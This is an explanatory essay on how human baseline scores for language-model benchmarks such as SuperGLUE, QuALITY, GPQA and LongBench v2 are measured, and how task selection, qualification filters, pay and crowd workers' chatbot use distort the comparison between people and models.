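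Even when cut to 500 examples, BERT's training data was 25 times what the workers saw. On the other hand, the workers could read instructions and had used English for years. The experiment shows that BERT needed many training examples to reach its scores, while people needed very few. Nangia and Bowman concluded that future benchmarks should focus on learning from small training sets. Models soon improved at this too. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a review of language models, reports that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for BERT with the full training sets.

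### SuperGLUE's task filter

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues used human scores to help decide which tasks to include. They issued a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. After rejecting those with unsuitable licences or complicated formats, they tested both people and a BERT-based model on the rest. They dropped tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for BERT. They kept only two GLUE tasks, RTE and the Winograd schemas, which were the hardest for models.

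The rule only lets through tasks on which people score high and models score low, the one combination that supports a claim that a task is hard yet solvable. These are some of the tasks that it excluded:

| Proposed task | Metric | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two similar Wikipedia sentences mean the same (PAWS) | Accuracy | 84% | 91.9% |
| Whether a Quora question is insincere | F1 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
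| How distressed the writer of a message is | Correlation | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Whether a search query is a well-formed question | Accuracy | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| Whether a descriptive tag fits a word or phrase | F1 | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Which of two people a pronoun refers to (GAP) | F1 | 94.9 | 91.0 |

Some of these tasks look poorly suited to any human test. To measure distress, for example, workers read a message that somebody had written after reading a news article and rated the writer's feelings from 1 to 7. The writer might have been far more upset than the message suggested, and even a careful worker could not have known.

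In one PAWS pair, the first sentence describes a ship in French service that met British frigates, and the second describes a ship in British service that met French ones. An attentive reader can see that these differ, so haste or unclear instructions probably lowered the human score, which was 84%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and on the workers' engagement and ability.

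The filter can therefore reject a task that careful people would find easy. That is a fairly minor mistake for a benchmark builder, who loses one usable task, whereas a lenient filter might let in questions that nobody can answer. But selecting tasks for a large gap also guarantees a large gap at launch. People began nearly 20 points ahead of the best BERT-based model on SuperGLUE, partly because of how the designers chose the tasks.

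### How SuperGLUE measured people

SuperGLUE's workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned an average of $23.75 an hour. In training, they could answer up to 30 examples and check each answer against the key. To qualify, they had to complete at least five and score at or above the median of everyone in training. This rule was stricter than GLUE's 65% threshold because it excluded roughly the lower half of trainees, although a worker might have qualified with five lucky answers. Wang and colleagues then collected five answers to each of 100 random items from each task's test set, a fifth as many items as GLUE's study had used. For the Winograd schemas, they used the whole test set of 146. As in GLUE's study, they took the majority vote as the group's answer.

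SuperGLUE's designers followed this procedure for only four of the eight main tasks. For the others they took human scores from earlier papers, including the 93.6 on RTE from Nangia and Bowman. Unlike GLUE's baseline, which used one method throughout, the human average of 89.8 combines results from five studies. The table compares this average with the scores of BERT++, the best of the designers' own models, and Microsoft's DeBERTa, as listed on the leaderboard on January 6, 2021.

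| Task | What the test-taker does | People | BERT++, 2019 | DeBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| CommitmentBank | Judges whether a speaker believes a statement | 97.4 | 87.6 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Marks every correct answer to a question | 66.9 | 47.1 | 76.0 |
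| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name in a news summary | 91.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Judges whether a text supports a statement | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Judges whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Judges what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3 |

The way the designers prepared CommitmentBank partly explains its high human score. They kept only items on which the original annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time, then trained their workers on some of the rejected, more ambiguous items, so the training was harder than the test.

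### When models passed the human scores

A model overtook GLUE's human baseline almost at once. Microsoft (2019) reported that MT-DNN reached 87.6 on June 6, less than two weeks after Nangia and Bowman had recorded 83.9 as the best score. Most of the gain came from WNLI, where a new method of comparing the pronoun with each noun it might refer to raised the score from 65.1 to 89.0, adding 2.7 points to the overall average. People were still almost seven points ahead on WNLI, but that gap no longer outweighed MT-DNN's leads on tasks such as QQP.

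By early July 2019, another model had reached 88.4, although it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. GLUE also has diagnostic items, which experts wrote to cover particular features of language and which do not count towards the average. Wang and colleagues report that models scored 0.42 on these items and people with expert training scored 0.80, using a three-answer version of the MCC.

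No model beat SuperGLUE's human baseline until about 20 months after the launch in May 2019, but models closed most of the gap in the first six months. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5, which scored 88.9 that October. In a talk the following month, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman (2019) pointed out that T5 was still six points behind people on the Winograd schemas and ten points behind on diagnostic items about phrases such as "with olives" and "with some friends". "I ate pizza with olives" implies that I ate olives, but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply that I ate the friends.

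DeBERTa scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, a tenth of a point above the human average. Endicott (2021), in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that a Google system built on T5 scored 90.2 on January 5, 2021, and that Microsoft retook the lead a day later with 90.3. For the 90.3 score, Microsoft combined the predictions of several DeBERTa models, much as the human baseline combines the answers of several people.

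*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a higher average did not mean that models had passed people on every task. DeBERTa was ahead on only three of the eight tasks. It led by 0.5 points overall and by nine on MultiRC, and without MultiRC people would have stayed ahead by 0.7. The human score for MultiRC came from an earlier paper and covered only part of the final test set, so it was weak evidence that the model had overtaken people. The T5 paper had also suggested that the metrics for MultiRC and ReCoRD might favour answers produced by machines. Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

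Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's designers, told *VentureBeat* in January 2021 that there was no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond a small margin. By October 2022 the top score had risen by only one more point, to 91.3.

Repeating the exercise with harder tasks was difficult because SuperGLUE's filter allowed only tasks that people could do after a few minutes of training and that the best models could not, and such tasks were running out. In his 2019 talk, Bowman already doubted that anyone could build another benchmark of this kind soon. He proposed, as one alternative, writing large sets of difficult questions on which people score above 99%, which he thought was possible but "slow, expensive, risky work".

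## How can comparing two groups or two time limits separate hard questions from bad ones?

SuperGLUE includes only tasks on which people scored high, which rules out questions that most people get wrong. A benchmark that includes such questions needs a way to exclude faulty ones, which MMWorld lacked. One way is to give the same questions to people who have what the task is meant to require, such as time to read or training in the subject, and to people who lack it.

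Suppose readers with plenty of time score 90% on a set of questions about a novel, while readers who get one minute per question score 40%. Faulty questions can't explain the 40%, because the other readers scored 90% on the same questions with the same answer key. Together, the scores show that most of the questions have answers a reader can find, but that finding them takes more than a minute. Neither score would show this alone, because trivial questions could also produce the 90% and faulty ones the 40%.

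Designers can also make this comparison for each question. If people get a question right with the resource and wrong without it, the question is probably sound and hard. If both groups get it right, it is sound but easy. If both get it wrong, it may be faulty or extremely hard, and designers usually discard it because they can't tell which.

The people without the resource have to try, or their low score shows only a lack of effort. The groups should also be alike in other ways. If the readers with more time were also better educated, the gap would reflect both advantages.

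### Time: QuALITY

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) varies how long people have to answer. Its four-choice questions are about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, since a program could probably do the same. One hard question is how a character called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. She is sorry she reacted before watching all of it, so a reader who finds only her first reaction will probably choose the wrong answer.

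Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, half of whom had taught English or literature. Two writers worked on each text and wrote ten questions each. A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions:

- Most readers without a time limit chose the answer the writer intended.
- Most of those readers judged the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong.

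Writers could have earned the bonus with muddled questions if it had depended only on hurried readers failing, and with trivial questions if it had depended only on the other two conditions. On average, 4.2 of a writer's ten questions qualified, so bonuses made up a little over a quarter of writers' pay. The writers worked in three rounds and saw the readers' results after each, so they could learn what other people found difficult. The researchers did not ask them to write questions that a model would miss, because models did so badly on long texts at the time that their mistakes would have taught the writers little.

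The readers were Mechanical Turk workers. Of the 148 who took a qualification test, 45 passed. The test included two deliberately ambiguous questions to check that workers could recognise a bad question. The researchers invited all 45 to do both the timed and the untimed work, so a difference in ability between two groups is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

In the timed test, five workers answered each question. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. They earned $0.20 for each right answer.

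The researchers wrote one in every ten questions themselves to check that workers were trying, and made these questions answerable in 45 seconds. Such a question might ask who said a particular line, which a worker could find by searching for the quotation. The workers got 83.8% of these checks right but only 48.2% of the hired writers' questions. They were evidently trying, so the lower score is good evidence that the writers' questions were hard to answer in 45 seconds.

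In the untimed test, workers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes. Three workers answered each question in the training set, and five answered each of the others. They also said whether each question had a single best answer. The answer key is the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if one answer got more than half the votes and most readers judged the question answerable and unambiguous. That left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, or 88.4%. They labelled a question hard if most of the hurried readers had missed it, which was true of 49.9% of the questions they kept.

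With only five hurried readers per question, chance affects many of these labels. If a question is impossible to answer in 45 seconds and all five readers guess, at least three will be right about 10% of the time, and the question will count as easy. If each reader has a 60% chance of finding the answer, the question will still count as hard about 32% of the time. The labels are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of questions than for judging a single one.

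The hurried readers' average score also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search the text. Some questions they missed early on might have been easy for them a few months later, so whether a question counts as hard in QuALITY depends partly on how much practice the readers had at skimming.

### QuALITY's fresh test

Individual untimed readers agreed with the final answer key 91.2% of the time, but their votes had helped decide that key. Pang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 20 of the texts, with 367 questions. For each text, three workers who had not seen it before answered the questions, and their answers did not affect the key.

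| Questions | Majority vote of three fresh readers |
|---|---|
| All 367 | 93.5% |
| Easy | 97.0% |
| Hard | 89.1% |

The best model at the time scored 55.4% on the full test set.

The fresh readers' score also limits how many questions can be unanswerable. Let *b* be the share of unanswerable questions, and suppose that careful readers can only guess at these, with a chance *c* of matching the key. Even if they get every other question right, their accuracy *a* can be at most (1 − *b*) + *bc*. Rearranging gives

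$$b\le\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

With *a* = 0.935 and *c* = 0.25, at most about 9% of the questions are unanswerable, leaving aside sampling error. For the hard questions, the limit is about 15%. These limits rise if readers can eliminate some options on a bad question. If they can always narrow the options to two, *c* is 0.5 and the overall limit is 13%. A large majority of the questions must still be sound, which we could not have learned from the hurried readers' score of 48.2%.

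Some of the difference between 97.0% and 89.1% probably comes from faulty questions. When a question has no right answer, hurried readers usually get it wrong, so it is classed as hard. The untimed readers judged hard questions answerable and unambiguous slightly less often (92.8%) than easy ones (95.1%). If the researchers had used only the timed test, they would have collected many more bad questions, as designers do when they keep only the questions that a model gets wrong.

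The evidence that hard questions require understanding the whole text is weaker. Untimed readers thought 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. Many hard questions may depend on a single passage that is difficult to find or interpret.

Some questions may be easy because their options give the answer away. The best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard questions. Hurried readers could use the same clues, and they had unlimited time to study the options. If the floor is 43.3% instead of the 25% expected from guessing, the best model that also saw the text has a corrected score of only 0.21, so most of its apparent success did not require the text.

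### Expertise: GPQA

Extra time does little to help someone who lacks the knowledge to understand a question. GPQA, a set of four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was therefore tested on people with and without advanced training in the question's field. The name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a capable outsider cannot find the answer by searching the web.

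GPQA's creator, David Rein, said in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* that a major motivation was the problem of supervising models on work that their supervisors lack the expertise to do. Researchers studying this problem need questions that experts can answer but intelligent people without the same training cannot. The comparison between experts and outsiders was therefore central to GPQA's purpose as well as a check on its quality.

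Each question went through five steps:

1. An expert wrote the question and its answer.
2. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A third expert tried to answer the revised version.
5. Three skilled non-experts, highly educated people from other fields, tried to answer it with access to the web.

The writer revised the question between the two expert tests to fix problems that the first validator had found, so that the second validator could show whether the new version worked. There was only one round of revision, so any problem that the second validator noticed stayed in the question.

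The expert validators matched the writers' answers 65% of the time on the unfiltered questions. According to the benchmark description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the skilled non-experts scored 34% (chance is 25%) despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

The non-experts could search the web, were offered large bonuses for correct answers and probably had more time per question than the experts. Search and effort are therefore unlikely to explain the experts' 31-point lead. The experts' training is a much better explanation, and the lead is strong evidence that many of the questions are answerable but hard for outsiders.

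But 65% is far less reassuring than the 93.5% on QuALITY. When an expert disagreed with the question's writer, either the question or the expert might have been wrong. GPQA's designers read all the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the rate from 65% to about 74%, since a quarter of the remaining 35% is roughly 9%.

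The 74% figure is the better guide to how many questions are sound, because an expert's mistake does not make a question faulty. The 65% figure is the right human baseline, because the experts did get those questions wrong, and a model gets no credit for answers it would later correct. The 74% also depends on how willing experts were to admit mistakes. Some may have deferred too readily to the question's writer, and others may never have noticed their mistakes.

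This design is expensive. By a rough calculation, each GPQA question needed two hours of work: 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each of the two expert validators and 20 for each of the three non-experts. Half of that time went to the non-experts, who the designers hoped would fail. At nearly $100 an hour, two hours of work comes to about $200 per question, compared with $9.10 in QuALITY. GPQA cost about $120,000 in total, and models have since saturated it, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

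### How choosing questions inflates the experts' score

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both expert validators got it right or one got it right and the other made a clear mistake. This selection removes many faulty or overly easy questions, but it also makes the validators' own scores on the subset misleading.

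Suppose designers have 1,000 sound questions. Any expert has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other 500, so experts average 60%. Two experts answer every question, and the designers keep only the questions that both get right.

| | Questions at the start | Chance that both experts are right | Questions kept | Right answers from a new expert |
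|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 500 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 320 | 256 |
| Harder questions | 500 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 288 |

The original two experts score 100% on the 400 remaining questions because the designers removed every question that either of them missed. A new expert of the same ability can expect to answer 288 correctly, or 72%. That expert scores 72% instead of 60% because the selection did make the test easier for experts. The original experts score 28 points higher still only because the designers kept the questions those two happened to get right.

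The general rule is simplest when one expert checks each question. Let *p* be the chance that an expert gets a particular question right. If *p* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*² across all the questions, and experts succeed or fail independently on each one, then the expected score of a new expert on the questions kept is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

If all the questions are equally difficult for experts, the variance is zero and a new expert will score the same on the kept questions as on the full set, even though the original expert will score 100% on the kept questions. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the more of the apparent improvement is real.

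A similar distortion lowers the non-experts' score. Suppose three people guess blindly on four-option questions, and designers keep only the questions that at least two of them miss. The three will average 17% on the remaining questions, although three new guessers would average 25%. Filtering on both groups therefore exaggerates the gap between them, because it raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score.

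### Diamond's two expert scores

Diamond's rule ensured that at least one of the two expert validators was right on every question. Their average score on the subset therefore had to be at least 50%, regardless of how they did on GPQA as a whole, and it was about 81%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still uses this score, given as 81.2%, as the human baseline. If the score averages both validators' answers, one of the two was wrong on about 38% of the Diamond questions, and those questions got in through the exception for clear mistakes.

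In 2024 OpenAI recruited other experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). They scored "just under 70%", according to a *Nature* news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI also gave 70% as the expert baseline in December 2025. These experts scored about 11 points lower than the validators whose answers had helped to select the questions.

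The selection effect predicts a drop, but it may not account for all 11 points. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of how many experts took part, how long they had or how closely the questions matched their specialities. Even experts in the same subfield can know different things, and a biochemist given questions on ecology may score much lower than one given questions on enzymes. Still, 70% is the better estimate of what a newly recruited expert would score, because it comes from experts whose answers didn't affect which questions were in the test.

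Whether a model beats human experts on Diamond can depend on which experts it is compared with. OpenAI's o1 scored 78% in September 2024, which is above the new experts' score but not the original validators'. OpenAI therefore called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond, while Stanford HAI says the first was a later model, o3.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of tests from a firm that compares models, describes Diamond as the 198 questions on which experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, but both scores come from the full collection. The original non-experts cannot have scored 34% on Diamond, because at most one of the three answered each question correctly, which limits their average to 33.3%.

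### Why fresh people solve the problem

When an expert picks the right option by luck, the question stays in the test and the lucky answer counts towards the expert's score. New experts will sometimes guess right too, but on different questions, and the questions they guess wrong are not removed. Their average therefore reflects how difficult the kept questions are. Davis and colleagues had no such group for their 60 Winograd questions.

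The new people should resemble the old ones in training and take the test under the same conditions. Otherwise a change in the score could come from the change of people, as it might for OpenAI's experts. QuALITY's fresh test did this well, because its new readers did the same untimed task as the earlier ones and differed mainly in not having seen the texts. But only the untimed readers were new. The original hurried readers could not have scored above 40% on the hard questions, since at most two of the five answered each one correctly. New hurried readers would probably have scored somewhat higher.

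Designers who can't afford a new group can reserve one of their validators for scoring. In the example above, they could keep the 600 questions that the first expert gets right and use only the second expert's answers as the baseline. The second expert would average 67% on them, the same as a new expert. However, this filter is weaker because only one expert has checked each question.

A few questions that nobody can really answer may pass the filter, because two experts guessing blindly among four options will both choose the keyed answer one time in sixteen. Experts can also reach the keyed answer for the wrong reasons. Testing a new group doesn't fix these questions, but if the group scores well below what the filter led designers to expect, the designers know to look at the questions again.

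### When selection lowers the human score

Selecting questions that people find hard can also make people look worse than they are. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 four-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. A reviewer tried to answer each question and could search within the text. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could answer "I don't know". The reviewers scored 53.7%, which the paper uses as its human baseline.

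The same reviews therefore both selected the questions and measured the people. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 of 100 questions right within three minutes and another 40 right after that, for a score of 60%. The 20 questions answered quickly go back for revision, which leaves 40 right answers on the other 80, or 50%. If the revised questions turn out like those 80, the final score will also be 50%. Part of this drop is real, because the revised questions are harder to answer quickly. But some of the quick right answers were lucky, and the procedure removed those while keeping all the unlucky wrong ones. New reviewers would probably score above 53.7%, so the 57.7% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview is weak evidence that it was better than people at the task.

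LongBench v2 also lacks a group that scores high. On questions about several academic papers or several government reports, the reviewers scored 22%, slightly below chance. Without untimed readers for comparison, these scores can't show whether the questions were sound. Bai and colleagues also compared the answers to 70 questions with the evidence that the question writers had supplied, and found 68 completely correct. This supports the answer key, but it doesn't show that people can solve the questions, because checking an answer with the evidence in hand is much easier than finding it in a long text.

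The same distortion can affect models' scores. In the interview with Rein, Beth Barnes, founder of the AI-testing organisation METR, said that choosing tasks on which current models do badly leads to "regression to the mean". Later models are likely to improve sharply on those tasks, partly because the designers had picked unusual weak spots.

*Tampered ML* (2026), which tests how well language models judge machine-learning research, handles a deliberately unrepresentative sample more carefully. Its human validators reviewed 210 items, with those that were difficult for models deliberately over-represented. The paper warns against treating the validators' success rates as human performance on the benchmark. To estimate how many of the benchmark's items are valid, it divides the items into four groups by model performance and weights each group by its share of the full benchmark.

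Suppose difficult items make up half of such a sample but only a fifth of the benchmark, and that 80% of the difficult items and 95% of the others are valid. The sample average is 87.5%, but the estimate for the benchmark is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 95% = 92%. This works because the designers know how they chose the sample and can assume that the items reviewed in each group are typical of that group. The same method could not correct the 81% on Diamond, because questions were kept or dropped based on the experts' own answers, and weighting those answers cannot separate the lucky ones from the rest.

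## Who should take the test, and under what conditions?

GPQA tested both experts and non-experts to support claims about both groups. The people tested should match the group a claim is about. A high score from forty chemists doesn't show that most adults can do a task, and chemists may still be able to do a task on which a random sample of adults scores low.

| Claim | People to recruit | Common substitute |
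|---|---|---|
| Most adults can do this | A sample that matches the adult population in age, education and first language | Whoever is on a crowd platform that day |
| Educated speakers can do this | Fluent speakers with a verified degree | Crowd workers who do well in a short practice |
| People can learn this with a little training | Ordinary readers who all get the same training | Only the trainees who did best |
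| Specialists can do this | People with verified training in the field of each question | People who tick a box for that field |

SuperGLUE made a claim about college-educated speakers but tested the better-performing half of a group of crowd workers, whose schooling may have varied widely.

### Self-declared experts

Crowd platforms let researchers filter workers by the skills they say they have. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how well these self-reported skills predict performance. Each of 73 people classified the word "they" in 48 Reddit comments as plural, as referring to nobody in particular ("if a customer complains, give them a refund"), or as referring to one specific person ("my dentist said they were moving"). The three categories were about equally common, so the chance level is about 33%.

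| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who did well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The crowd workers came from Prolific, a platform many academic researchers use, and all were native English speakers. Those who declared themselves experts in "English language" did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects that many of them did not take the term to mean linguistics, which is plausible, since a keen writer or a language teacher might claim the same expertise.

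The students scored 12 points higher than the self-declared experts, although English was not their first language. With only seven students, this gap is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104); chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped. The study is therefore good evidence that the platform's label was useless for this task, but weak evidence that the students were better.

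A safer way to find specialists is to check their degrees or give them a few questions from the field that are not in the benchmark. Researchers can also recruit through people who know the candidates' work, as Hartmann did with the students.

All the participants were women aged 20 to 27, because Hartmann expected this group to be best at the task. That made sense for a study meant to compare models with the research assistants a linguist might hire. But it means none of the three scores measures how well most adults would do.

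### Instructions and practice

People who misunderstand the instructions will lose marks on questions they could have answered. Participants in the pronoun study were told, in a 250-word explanation, to label words such as "everyone" and "nobody" as plural, but also that statements about all members of a group were generic. Many people followed the general rule and marked "everyone" as generic, while models tended to follow the explicit instruction and mark it as plural. Accepting "generic" on the three affected items would have raised the better participants' average score from 78.5% to 79.7%. The effect is small, but a similar contradiction in a more common category could lower people's scores much more.

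Asking people to explain the task before they start can reveal whether they have misunderstood it. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, had crowd workers read definitions and worked examples, then summarise the instructions in their own words before starting. Trying the test on a few people first also helps, especially if they can say why they chose each answer.

Practice with feedback, as in GLUE's training, gives people some of the advantage that models get from training on the benchmark, but it also teaches them the quirks of the answer key. After enough examples, they may give answers they would not have thought right on their own. Designers should test some people before any practice if they want to know whether an ordinary reader would arrive at the keyed answer, and after practice if they want to know whether people can learn the task.

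### Qualifying tests and catch questions

A qualifying test can remove people who click at random, but it can also remove people who try hard and find the task difficult.

Suppose that in a group of 100 workers, half answer 90% of questions correctly and half answer 60%, for an average of 75%. If the designers require nine right answers on ten qualifying questions, about 37 of the stronger workers and about two of the weaker ones will pass, and they will average 88% on the main test. The scores alone can't show whether the weaker workers were careless or careful. If they were careless, 88% is the better estimate of what people can do, but if they were careful, the 13-point increase comes only from leaving them out.

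Zhang and colleagues show how severe such filtering can be. To find people to judge article summaries, they considered only US workers on Mechanical Turk who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. Of the 200 who took part, 62 failed a simple attention check, and only 26 made at most one mistake on the qualifying questions. Twelve workers finished the next stage, which was about an hour of further rating.

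A score from those 12 people would describe the most accurate and persistent 6% of an already experienced group, so calling it the performance of "crowd workers" would be misleading. Selecting workers who agree with one another also does not guarantee that they are right. The 12 agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same ratings, but on a later sample their judgments matched expert judgments less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped.

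Catch questions are a gentler filter. Anyone paying attention should get them right, such as an instruction to ignore the question and choose a particular answer. They require hardly any skill, so failing one is better evidence of carelessness than failing a difficult qualifying question. QuALITY's timed test used easy questions about the text as catch questions.

In the pronoun study, each person's 48 items included four that could only be solved by opening the original discussion. Hartmann excluded anyone who scored below chance on these four, that is, anyone who got none or one right. Four questions are too few to separate careful people from careless ones reliably. Somebody who guesses blindly among three options will pass the check 41% of the time, and somebody with a 70% chance of getting each item right will fail it 8% of the time.

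Hartmann then kept the better-scoring half of the remaining participants and reported their average of 78.5% as an estimate of what selected research assistants would achieve. This estimate has the same selection effect as GPQA's, because the same answers were used to choose the people and to measure them. If forty people each had a 70% chance of getting each item right, their scores would still vary by chance, and the top half would average about 75%. Choosing people by their scores on one half of the items and measuring them on the other half would avoid this.

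### Pay and bonuses

ReCoRD, the missing-name task, had the lowest known pay rate behind SuperGLUE's human scores. According to Declerck and colleagues, its 2,257 crowd workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, about half the US federal minimum wage. SuperGLUE's designers paid $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may be one reason models scored so far above people on ReCoRD.

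It is reasonable to suspect that pay affected the results, but the comparison cannot confirm this because ReCoRD also differs from the other tasks in its texts, its questions and how answers are marked. To measure the effect of pay, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to different pay rates for the same questions.

How researchers pay people also matters. A fixed fee per question rewards speed, since working twice as fast doubles a person's hourly pay. Researchers sometimes encourage haste directly. For the first version of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, researchers paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to complete five questions in two minutes, which left 24 seconds to find and mark each answer in a paragraph. The best systems later beat the human score by 8.3 points, and some of that lead may reflect the pace set for the workers.

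A bonus for each right answer gives people a reason to slow down and check their work. It can be especially useful for a group the designers expect to fail, such as GPQA's non-experts. But a bonus also makes it more tempting to get answers from a friend or a chatbot, so it works best when someone can check for outside help.

Workers who charge less can cost more once unreliable answers are discarded. Hartmann's self-declared experts cost $40.98 per 100 classified comments, but the filtering removed 23 of the 41 experts. If only the remaining experts' answers are counted, the cost rises to $93.33 per 100, compared with $68.75 for the local students.

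### Giving people and models the same test

A comparison between people and models is easiest to interpret when both get the same items, instructions, examples, tools and time, and are scored the same way. Few human baselines meet all these conditions. In SuperGLUE, for example, models answered the whole test set for each task, while people answered only a sample, which for BoolQ was 3% of the test set.

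Differences in items can change how large a lead appears. The best participant in the pronoun study, one of the students, scored 95.7%. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5% on all the items that people saw, a gap of 1.2 points. But the student had classified only one of the four blocks of comments, which happened to be hard for models. When Hartmann compared them on that student's items alone, the best model scored 89.9%, and the gap grew to 5.8 points. (The highest of 73 human scores probably also owes something to luck.)

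Examples can matter even more. In a 2022 paper, Andrew Lampinen re-examined earlier work on nested sentences, such as "The songs that the singer near the windows writes are sad." To know that "writes" is correct, a reader has to connect it to "singer" and ignore the plural nouns "songs" and "windows." That work had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than language models, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models had to continue each sentence without preparation.

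Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, which was much less material than people had received in training. The models then consistently outperformed the earlier human results, and they could also handle more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that, before practising, people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences. So preparation explained at least part of the apparent difference in grammatical ability.

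In the pronoun study, by contrast, people practised on ten items that the models were not given. The best models still scored far above the average person, so a lack of practice cannot explain why people scored lower.

When a task calls for written answers, those from people and models also need to be marked in the same way. *KnowMe-Bench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), contains questions about long autobiographical novels. Some are factual, such as what gifts a mother brought to a teacher, and others are about motives, such as how a narrator weighs academic success against belonging to her neighbourhood. Three people with master's-level training in literature or linguistics wrote answers, and so did the models. GPT-4o, a language model, marked all the answers using the same scoring guide, with no indication of which came from people.

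| Questions about | Experts | Best model, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and timing | 96.5 | 75.4 |
| Order and causes of events | 88.0 | 62.5 |
| Motives and principles | 83.5 | 22.6 |

The figures for the best model do not match the paper's full results. On the two tasks about motives and principles, one system scored 55.7 and 41.3, averaging 48.5, so the experts' lead is about 35 points, not 61. On the two tasks about the order and causes of events, no system scored above 52.9, so the experts' lead may be larger than the table suggests.

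Using the same judge for everyone removes one source of bias, since human markers might be more generous to people or interpret the scoring guide differently for each group. The scoring may still be unfair, because a model judge may give higher scores to answers written in the style of other models. Here, that bias would have lowered the experts' scores, so it can't explain their lead.

The experts could consult the original novel whenever they wanted, but the plain models received only the beginning and the most recent part because the novels were too long for them. Other systems searched the text and retrieved fragments. The results are useful for comparing complete systems with expert readers, but they don't show how well models and people understand the same pages.

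Identical conditions are sometimes impossible or pointless. People need breaks, models need to be told what format to answer in, and the same time limit affects them differently. When conditions have to differ, designers can choose them to suit the claim. To show that a task is solvable, they should give people whatever time and tools a careful person would normally use. If the claim is that a model is better than people, they need to show that people would not do as well under the model's conditions.

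### Crowd workers who use AI

The human baselines for GLUE, SuperGLUE and QuALITY all predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, researchers who test people online have had to worry that some answers come from a language model.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use chatbots. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. The program classified between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 workers, and chatbots are unusually convenient for summarising.

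More recent evidence shows that the rate of AI use depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a five-minute survey about drones, run in July and August 2025, that recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. These checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may be too high, because some people might have clicked "yes" to the AI question without reading it.

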